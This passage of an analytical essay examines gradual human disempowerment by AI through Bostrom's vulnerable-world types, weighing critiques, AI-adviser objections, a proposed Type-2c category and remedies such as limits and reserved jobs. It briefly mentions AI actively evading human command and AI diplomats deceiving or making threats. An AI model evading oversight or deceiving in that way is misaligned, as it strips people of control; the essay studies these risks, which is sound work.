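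Disagreement can also combine with competition. Suppose only 30 of the hundred firms think the handoffs are safe and go ahead. The other 70 expect a disaster and would keep their staff if their rivals did, but they can't risk falling behind, so all hundred automate. Correcting the 30 firms' mistake would have prevented this, and so would a binding majority vote. Since the vote would have stopped the handoffs, Bostrom's rule excludes Type-0, and Type-2b is the closest match. This mixture is probably the most realistic of these cases, because opinion about AI is divided. Jedlička notes that even prominent AI experts range from highly optimistic to highly pessimistic.

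Finally, people may see the danger only after the handoffs, when they may no longer be able to reverse them. At the time they would have voted to continue, so the case resembles Type-0, but later they would vote to go back. If they could still go back together, for instance by having forty firms rehire their staff at once, they would face an ordinary coordination problem. But if disempowerment were permanent in the sense used in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, with no realistic way back, even perfect coordination would not reverse it.

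### Can a risk be hidden if people argue about it?

Type-0 requires a hidden risk, but researchers have been debating the risk of gradual disempowerment in public since January 2025.

A risk can be publicly discussed while the reason to take it seriously stays hidden. Before Bostrom used the accelerator disaster as his example, physicists had published analyses concluding that the chance of it was negligible. Bostrom thinks that if such a disaster did happen, the most likely explanation would be an unnoticed flaw in the analysis, like the one in the Castle Bravo calculation.

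Gradual disempowerment differs from the accelerator case because no comparable analysis has shown that its probability is negligible. Anyone who goes ahead despite the warnings is taking a risk they could have known about. If a well-coordinated world accepted a 5 per cent chance of disempowerment in return for cures and cheap goods, and disempowerment followed, that would be bad luck rather than a coordination failure, but the risk would not have been hidden. Type-0 fits better if most people never hear the warnings, or if experts examine them and wrongly dismiss them.

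### Would people notice and resist?

Kulveit and his co-authors think people might see what was happening and still fail to stop it. They cite the lobbying power of automated firms and the competitive pressure on anyone who holds out. They add that AI could give states far more influence over culture and behavior, which might make it harder for citizens to organize.

Jedlička's August 2026 paper is the most detailed criticism of this part of the argument. He argues that their account lacks opposition and other feedback that would slow the process because they habitually treat people as onlookers while technology develops by itself. He adds that they barely consider revolt because they assume AI-assisted security forces would prevent it.

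Jedlička cites several examples of resistance. English textile workers known as Luddites broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and farm workers attacked threshing machines in the 1830s. The Writers Guild of America demanded protection from AI in its 2023 strike, and other opponents of AI have gone on hunger strike or tried to corrupt its training data. Jedlička adds that the workers now at risk are often highly skilled professionals, who may be better at organizing than earlier protesters.

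Jedlička also argues that people respond to what they expect as well as to what has happened. If customers believe that a bank is about to fail, they withdraw their money and the bank fails, even if it was sound. A widespread belief that AI is about to take over could likewise cause an upheaval before any machine is capable of it. He calls this a "social singularity", by analogy with the technological singularity, a hypothetical point at which AI transforms everything. A prediction of disempowerment could then provoke people to prevent it.

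Jedlička also doubts that AI would spread in the same way everywhere. The European Union has strong traditions of regulation and workers' rights, while China's government tightly controls its economy. These differences are a reason to doubt the "global and permanent" disempowerment that Kulveit and colleagues describe, unless competition forces the more cautious countries to follow the others.

The historical examples are weaker evidence than they appear. Jedlička acknowledges that the direct impact of the machine-breaking was often short-lived. The British government sent soldiers against the Luddites, and the looms stayed in use. The writers won limits on how studios could use AI, but they did it by withholding scripts the studios needed. If people lose leverage as they hand more over to AI, resistance is most likely to work early, when the danger is least obvious. Jedlička's point about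 expectations matters here because people can act on a forecast without waiting for proof.

He also concedes that a failed revolt could strengthen the existing order for decades or even permanently. Societies have often escaped from technological traps, but he warns against assuming that they always will. He thinks events might follow the gradual scenario for a long time before unrest suddenly interrupted them. His critique is therefore a good reason to doubt a smooth slide into disempowerment, but not to expect resistance to succeed.

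People might also be politically active without resisting the handoffs. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Duvenaud imagined citizens who live on a government income and become something like full-time activists, because the only way to get richer is to persuade the government to give their group more. They would compete with one another for money and might have little time or reason to challenge the system that paid them.

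According to *Memetic Capture* (2026), a paper on AI's influence over culture, people can in principle recognize that they are losing economic or political power, but cultural losses may be harder to notice because culture shapes the preferences by which people judge them. If AI gradually changed what people found meaningful or worth defending, they might experience this as wanting different things, without feeling that they had lost anything. The paper concludes that consumer boycotts, elections and public consultations would not be enough to protect them.

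This could happen, but people often notice cultural change and complain about it, especially if they are old enough to remember what came before. The claim is more convincing over several generations than over a decade. It also complicates the test of what people would choose together. A population whose preferences had changed might vote for the new arrangement without making a mistake by its own standards, even though its grandparents would have rejected it.

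### Would AI advisers solve the problem?

In an online discussion of *Gradual Disempowerment*, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt suggested that even if AI can make disempowerment more likely, it might also help people avoid it. He assumed that developers could align AI systems with individual users at little extra cost. People could then ask their systems where a proposed way of running a company or a country would lead, and choose something else if the answer was total human disempowerment. Duvenaud called this an obvious objection that the paper had not directly addressed.

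Good advice of this kind could correct a shared mistake. To address competition, Greenblatt also argued that shareholders and politicians want to keep their own power, so each would have a selfish reason to use an AI system that protected it. Human owners could let these systems run everything and still decide what to do with the profits. Greenblatt accepted that power might end up extremely unequal, but thought that at least some humans would stay in control.

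Another participant in the discussion replied with a simple model. Two groups compete, and only the more powerful one survives. Group A tells its AI to make the group as powerful as possible. Group B does the same, but requires that its humans stay in charge. Group A should win because its AI has no such restriction, and its humans then lose control.

Greenblatt answered that the restriction could put group B at almost no disadvantage. Its AI could pursue power exactly as group A's does, and leave the humans to decide eventually how to use it. The disadvantage would be larger if alignment was still unsolved. In his example, each group is equally likely to be ahead, by anything up to three months. Group B spends one month on safety, which leaves it a 1 in 3 chance of still being ahead, and the safety work succeeds half the time. So its chance of winning with its humans in control is 1 in 6,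 compared with 1 in 2 if alignment were already solved.

The total harm depends largely on whether people lose power once or repeatedly. A group that gives up 1 per cent of its power once keeps 99 per cent of what it would have had, but a group that falls behind by 1 per cent every year has only about half of what it would have had after 70 years.

Kulveit objected that companies and governments would have AI systems too, and probably better ones. Today a person who sues a large company faces a richer opponent, but the lawyers on both sides are human, and the company can't be much cleverer than its cleverest employee. In the future, the person might have a cheap AI system while the company had a far more capable one. A company's systems could also work together toward one goal more easily than millions of personal advisers with different goals. Kulveit thinks personal advisers would help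 somewhat, but people would also need a state committed to protecting their influence.

People may not ask for advice, or may ignore it. One commenter pointed out that Hugo Chávez, Venezuela's former president, imposed price controls even though he could have consulted the world's best economists, who would have warned him against them. An adviser that told people what they wanted to hear could be more popular than an honest one.

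Duvenaud defended the claim that even fully aligned advisers might fail to solve collective problems, but added, "I'm not certain about this." He thinks the answer depends on whether such problems get easier or harder when everyone becomes smarter together. He imagined several small states in an arms race, each with its own AI diplomat. The diplomats might negotiate an end to the race. Or they might compete to be the first to make a threat they couldn't take back, and the less sophisticated ones might refuse any compromise for fear that a complicated deal would eventually leave them powerless.

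No one has yet tested this with AI systems that represent whole countries, and there are reasons to expect either result. AI systems that are better diplomats than people might find agreements that people would miss, or reliable ways to check that the other side is keeping its promises. They might also be better at deception and at making threats credible.

Duvenaud's other example is a population of monkeys living in a valuable forest beside a human city. Some have human representatives who sincerely look after their interests. But these representatives can't always create wealth as effectively as humans who work for themselves, so they gradually become a small and weak group. Companies and governments bid up the price of the forest or tax it heavily. Even monkeys with investments eventually have to sell their land, and then go broke paying rent.

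The monkeys' representatives are loyal and can see what is happening, so neither bad advice nor ignorance explains the outcome. Duvenaud thinks people might be fine if coordination is easy. He fears that if it is hard, they may walk into the trap "with eyes wide open". A disaster of that kind could not be Type-0, because its victims would have understood the risk and would have stopped if they could have acted together.

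## Whether the typology needs a new category

If people want to stop handing power to AI but can't agree on how, the closest fit among Bostrom's types is Type-2b. But Type-2b still describes each action as "slightly damaging", which is an odd description of a firm's first useful delegation to AI. There are four ways to deal with this problem.

- Keep Type-2b and read "damaging" as "contributing to the damage".
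- Reword the definition so that the harm belongs to the total.
- Add a type for acts that do good until too many people perform them, or until they combine with other acts.
- Leave the typology alone and describe the danger in other terms.

### Keeping or rewording Type-2b

The best argument for keeping Type-2b comes from the way Bostrom divides his types. In his conclusion, he traces both kinds of Type-2 vulnerability to harmful incentives, which affect either a few powerful states or "a large number of weak actors". On this account, Type-2a and Type-2b differ in the number and power of the actors, not in how much harm each act does on its own. A million firms with purchasing agents are a large number of weak actors, so if their handoffs did add up to devastation, they would belong to Type-2b.

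The main objection is that most readers will read the formal definition literally. A regulator who hears that AI purchasing is "slightly damaging" will look for the damage, find instead that a website was ready a week early, and perhaps conclude there is no danger.

Rewording the definition would avoid this. The simplest change is to delete "slightly damaging", but then the definition covers too much. In a very sensitive climate, eating breakfast might qualify, because people who never ate could not burn any fuel. A more careful version would describe a level of technology at which a great many actors face incentives to take some action that adds slightly to a total, and the resulting total is enough to devastate civilization. This version excludes eating breakfast, because one more breakfast adds almost nothing to the carbon in the air.

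This writes the contribution reading into the definition. It covers the same cases as a generous reading of Bostrom's words, but readers don't have to know how to interpret his wording. Someone might object that it puts an act that does harm from the start in the same type as one that does a lot of good at first, when the two may need different treatment.

### Describing the danger in other terms

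Some researchers describe slow AI catastrophes without using Bostrom's types. The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, distinguishes "decisive" catastrophes, such as a sudden takeover by a superintelligent system, from "accumulative" ones. In an accumulative catastrophe, many smaller disruptions weaken economies, governments and public trust, until a modest shock causes a collapse from which civilization can't recover. Kasirzadeh compares this to greenhouse gases, where each emission seems minor. In her example, set in 2040, fake videos and misinformation have made rational public debate nearly impossible, networks of hijacked household devices attack power grids, and automation has eliminated almost 40 per cent of the jobs that existed before 2025. (Jedlička objects that nobody in this story mounts any meaningful opposition.)

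Nearly everything that happens in Kasirzadeh's scenario is harmful at the time, so the scenario shares the assumption that each act does slight harm and doesn't help classify delegation that works well. The scenario also ends with institutions breaking down, whereas in gradual disempowerment they might run smoothly without people.

"Passive loss of control" fits useful handoffs better. Overman and Bayati (2025), in *The Oversight Game*, take the term from the International AI Safety Report, which contrasts it with active loss of control, where an AI deliberately evades human command. In the passive kind, people trust a system more than they should, or its decisions become too numerous or complex for them to check. Neither requires a harmful step. Overman and Bayati propose an arrangement in which the system chooses whether to act or ask, and a person chooses whether to trust or supervise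 it. This could help an organization control its own AI, but a government that supervised all its systems perfectly might still stop needing its citizens' work.

The term also leaves open who loses control, and of what. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* defines control as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them. By this definition, people can lose control without AI gaining it, and they can lose it at one level but keep it at a higher one. A mayor who doesn't understand the software that schedules the city's buses may still be able to decide which neighborhoods they serve.

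Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, goes further and describes each risk along seven dimensions, including whether anyone intends the harm, whether it arises from one agent or from several interacting, and whether it falls on outsiders. Chin links remedies to these dimensions. For harm to outsiders, they include impact assessments and mechanism design, which means writing rules that give people a reason to avoid the harm. With this method, a handoff and an emission could be alike on some dimensions and differ on others, so nobody would have to decide whether they are the same kind of thing.

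These descriptions may be more accurate than any single type. However, Bostrom designed his types to answer whether civilization would be devastated unless states became much better at policing or cooperating, and someone who describes gradual disempowerment in other terms still has to answer that question.

### A fifth possibility

David Manheim's *Systemic Fragility as a Vulnerable World* (2018) suggests adding to Bostrom's list "a fifth possibility", in which a civilization never draws a black ball from the urn but collapses because it has accumulated too many white and gray ones. This appears to be the only published proposal to add to the list.

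The reason, as Manheim explains in *The Fragile World Hypothesis*, is that useful technologies come to depend on one another. If a system needs 50 parts, and each has an independent 1 per cent chance of failing this year, the chance that at least one will fail is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or about 39 per cent. A farm once needed a family, a blacksmith and some draft animals, but a modern one may need satellites, computer chips and distant servers. Dependence can be hard to see. After the 2011 tsunami in Japan, carmakers discovered that all their suppliers of metallic paint bought pigment from the same factory, which had shut down. Manheim hypothesises that if technological development continues indefinitely, such fragility will grow until a shock big enough to cause complete collapse is almost certain.

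This is the closest published idea to a disaster made of beneficial steps, but it doesn't quite fit AI handoffs. Manheim compares complexity to pollution. A firm can lose no more than its own existence, so it spends less on resilience than would be best for everyone who depends on it, and its decision slightly harms others. He also considers fragile worlds a subclass or example of Bostrom's vulnerable worlds. Like Kasirzadeh, he is concerned with systems that stop working.

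### A candidate definition and three tests

A type for useful handoffs would need its own definition. The following one is new. It adapts Bostrom's wording, but neither he nor Manheim has proposed it.

*Type-2c vulnerability: a level of technology at which, if the world is still in the semi-anarchic default condition, very many people and organizations have reason to take an action that does no net harm while few have taken it, but which they will by default take so often, or in such combination with other actions, that they devastate civilization.*

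The definition says "while few have taken it" because, by the sum argument, acts that add up to a disaster can't all be beneficial.

Antibiotics are a useful test. A course of antibiotics can save a patient's life and stop an infection from spreading, but it also gives resistant bacteria an advantage. The economist Diane Coyle lists antibiotic resistance alongside climate change as a collective-action problem. Resistance would have to kill about 1.2 billion people to meet Bostrom's threshold. If it did, because it spread much more easily than it really does and chemists could find no new drugs, the first courses would still have done far more good than harm, and the case would be Type-2c.

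But it would also be Type-2b, on either the external-harm or the contribution reading, because each course makes resistance slightly more common. Fossil fuels, Bostrom's own example of Type-2b, would also fit the new type, because the first tonnes of coal probably did more good than harm, even in a world with a very sensitive climate. This suggests that the new type's definition is too broad.

Road traffic raises a different problem. Suppose a trip takes 20 minutes when up to 1,000 cars use a road, and each further car adds 0.02 minutes, or just over a second, to everyone's trip. Each driver thinks the trip is worth making if it takes less than an hour.

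| Cars on the road | Minutes per trip | Drivers' total gain, in hours |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 |
| 1,000 | 20 | 667 |
| 1,500 | 30 | 750 |
| 3,000 | 60 | 0 |

Drivers keep joining until the trip takes an hour and the whole gain is lost. This pattern fits the definition except that the harm does not devastate civilization. Congestion also limits itself, because drivers feel the delay and stay at home before the total gain falls below zero. But a firm that hands over a function may never notice any resulting loss of human influence.

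The firm that lets an AI agent buy a sign-in service easily meets the early part of the definition, since its purchase probably does no net harm. Handoffs meet the rest only if they lead to disempowerment and a permanent loss of influence is "at least as bad as" Bostrom's thresholds. Both conditions apply to Type-2b too, so the new type doesn't avoid them.

The words about combination are meant to cover cases like a government that automates its army and later gets most of its taxes from automated firms. But they are too broad, because nearly any useful activity might be part of some disastrous combination. Air travel and research on dangerous viruses, for example, are both useful, but together they could turn a laboratory leak into a pandemic.

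A stricter definition could require that the early acts do no external harm. Antibiotics and coal would then return to Type-2b, as long as each dose or tonne does slight harm to others. But how we classify AI handoffs would depend on whether a slight loss of leverage is a harm. A republican and someone who cares only about welfare could agree on every fact about the sign-in service and still put it in different types.

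### What Bostrom's four remedies could do

A new type might be worth having despite these problems if it called for different remedies. Bostrom considers four ways to stabilize a vulnerable world: restricting technological development, changing people's motives, establishing extremely effective preventive policing, and establishing effective global governance.

He thinks stopping technological development is unrealistic, since it would mean ending nearly all invention. He prefers "differential technological development", which means slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up protective ones. For example, he would discourage research into a laser method of enriching uranium, because cheaper nuclear energy would hardly make up for easier access to bombs. With AI, it is harder to separate the dangers from the advantages. The same software may give people a decision on their benefit claim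 within a day and make officials unnecessary. Developers could still prioritize tools that help people check and challenge automated decisions. The proposed cap on AI accuracy would be a more drastic restriction.

Bostrom doesn't expect greater altruism to prevent many Type-2b disasters, but it would at least discourage people from doing things they knew harmed others. When people see no harm in an action, altruism may encourage it instead. A hospital manager who cares about patients has an extra reason to adopt AI scheduling if patients would be treated sooner.

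The hundred handoffs whose harm to others rises from 0.04 to 4 show what is missing. Firms that cared about everyone equally and knew these figures would stop after the 24th or 25th handoff. Equally caring firms that saw only the benefits would continue to the hundredth. They would need better information, and more kindness wouldn't supply it. (Bostrom notes that slightly more benevolent people might also cooperate better and support stronger governance, which could help once someone had convinced them of the danger.)

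The most extreme form of preventive policing that Bostrom describes is a "High-tech Panopticon", in which everyone wears a tag with cameras and microphones, and AI flags suspicious activity for human officers to review. If this cost $140 per person a year, covering the whole world would cost less than 1 per cent of global GDP. Bostrom thinks a Type-2b vulnerability doesn't call for more intensive surveillance unless the destructive behavior is very hard to observe.

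Handoffs can be hard to observe. A bank might have an employee sign every loan decision even though she always approves what the software recommends. A Panopticon would be a poor way to detect such handoffs, because it would itself hand much of the work of the police to AI. Bostrom also suggests that society could drift into near-total surveillance because each step was convenient. Ordinary audits would be safer if auditors checked whether employees ever overruled the software.

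Global governance addresses the competition between countries. A country that limits handoffs may fall behind one that doesn't, and an effective global institution could make both limit them. Bostrom doubts that states could create one quickly. During the Cold War, both superpowers accepted that nuclear war was a real threat, yet decades of effort produced only limited disarmament. He warns that states might have very little time between recognizing a danger and having to act, or none if the danger is easy to deny. Gradual disempowerment would be especially easy to deny, because opponents of a treaty could point to cheaper goods and shorter queues.

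Manheim reaches a similar conclusion about fragile worlds. He thinks that restricting technology and improving global governance would plausibly help a great deal, but that preventive policing and a narrower range of motives would not.

### Limits, reserved functions and a way back

Banning useful acts because they cause harm also gives up their benefits. If the city closed the congested road, drivers would gain nothing from it, which is no better than the worst traffic jam. A limit of 1,500 cars would give them 750 hours. Similarly, a ban on all hundred handoffs would prevent a loss of 102 but also give up the gain of 12 from the first 24, which a limit on the total could keep. Governments could set the limit directly or use a price, such as the proposed tax on automation.

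A limit requires something to count. Officials can measure carbon dioxide in tonnes, but no common unit covers both a software purchase and the replacement of a police force. According to *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, the remedies Kulveit and his co-authors propose include estimating how far people have been disempowered, as well as preventing excessive AI influence and strengthening human influence. Without a good estimate of disempowerment, a limit on the number of handoffs could be far too strict for some functions and far too loose for others.

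Reserving some jobs for people may be more practical. At the power company with 600 essential jobs, a strike by 70 per cent of the staff succeeds until the company hands over the 428th job to AI. If a law reserved 173 of those jobs for people, the staff could still stop the supply, and the company could automate the other 427. In government, the strongest candidates are jobs in which a refusal can stop an abuse of power, such as those of soldiers, police officers and the people who count votes.

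This protection results in worse work if machines would do the reserved jobs better. It fails if people hold those jobs in name only, like the bank employee who approves every recommendation.

Reversibility becomes more important when nobody can see the harm at the time of the act. A government that doesn't know where the threshold is may set its limit too high, and then people's best hope is to undo some of the handoffs. Being able to undo them would also help if everyone had wrongly believed they were safe, as in a case resembling Type-0.

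According to Manheim, going back gets harder because companies discard old equipment and older workers leave, taking their techniques with them. A problem may appear only when newer systems are four or five steps beyond the last safe point, and by then it may be impossible to restore the old ones in time. He adds that firms can make this worse by preventing most small failures, because failures prompt people to look for hidden weaknesses. An organization that never has to work without its AI may not know that it has lost the ability to do so. Regular drills would reveal this, but an organization will probably hold too few unless a regulator requires them, because others share the benefit of its resilience.

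All these measures would also suit more familiar Type-2b problems. Climate policy mostly aims to limit total emissions without forbidding every fire, and people can support it without believing that the first coal furnace did more harm than good. The right limit depends on how the harm grows. If every act does the same net harm, as in the second example of the layoff model, the best number of acts is zero. If the harm rises gradually, some acts are worth allowing. If it comes at an unknown threshold, a cautious government would set the limit well below where it expects the threshold to be.

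Emissions could follow any of these patterns, so a new type for useful acts would do little to help governments choose a remedy. Rewording Type-2b seems better. The new wording could add that the first acts may do more good than harm, so that regulators would not wait for an obviously harmful handoff before considering a limit.
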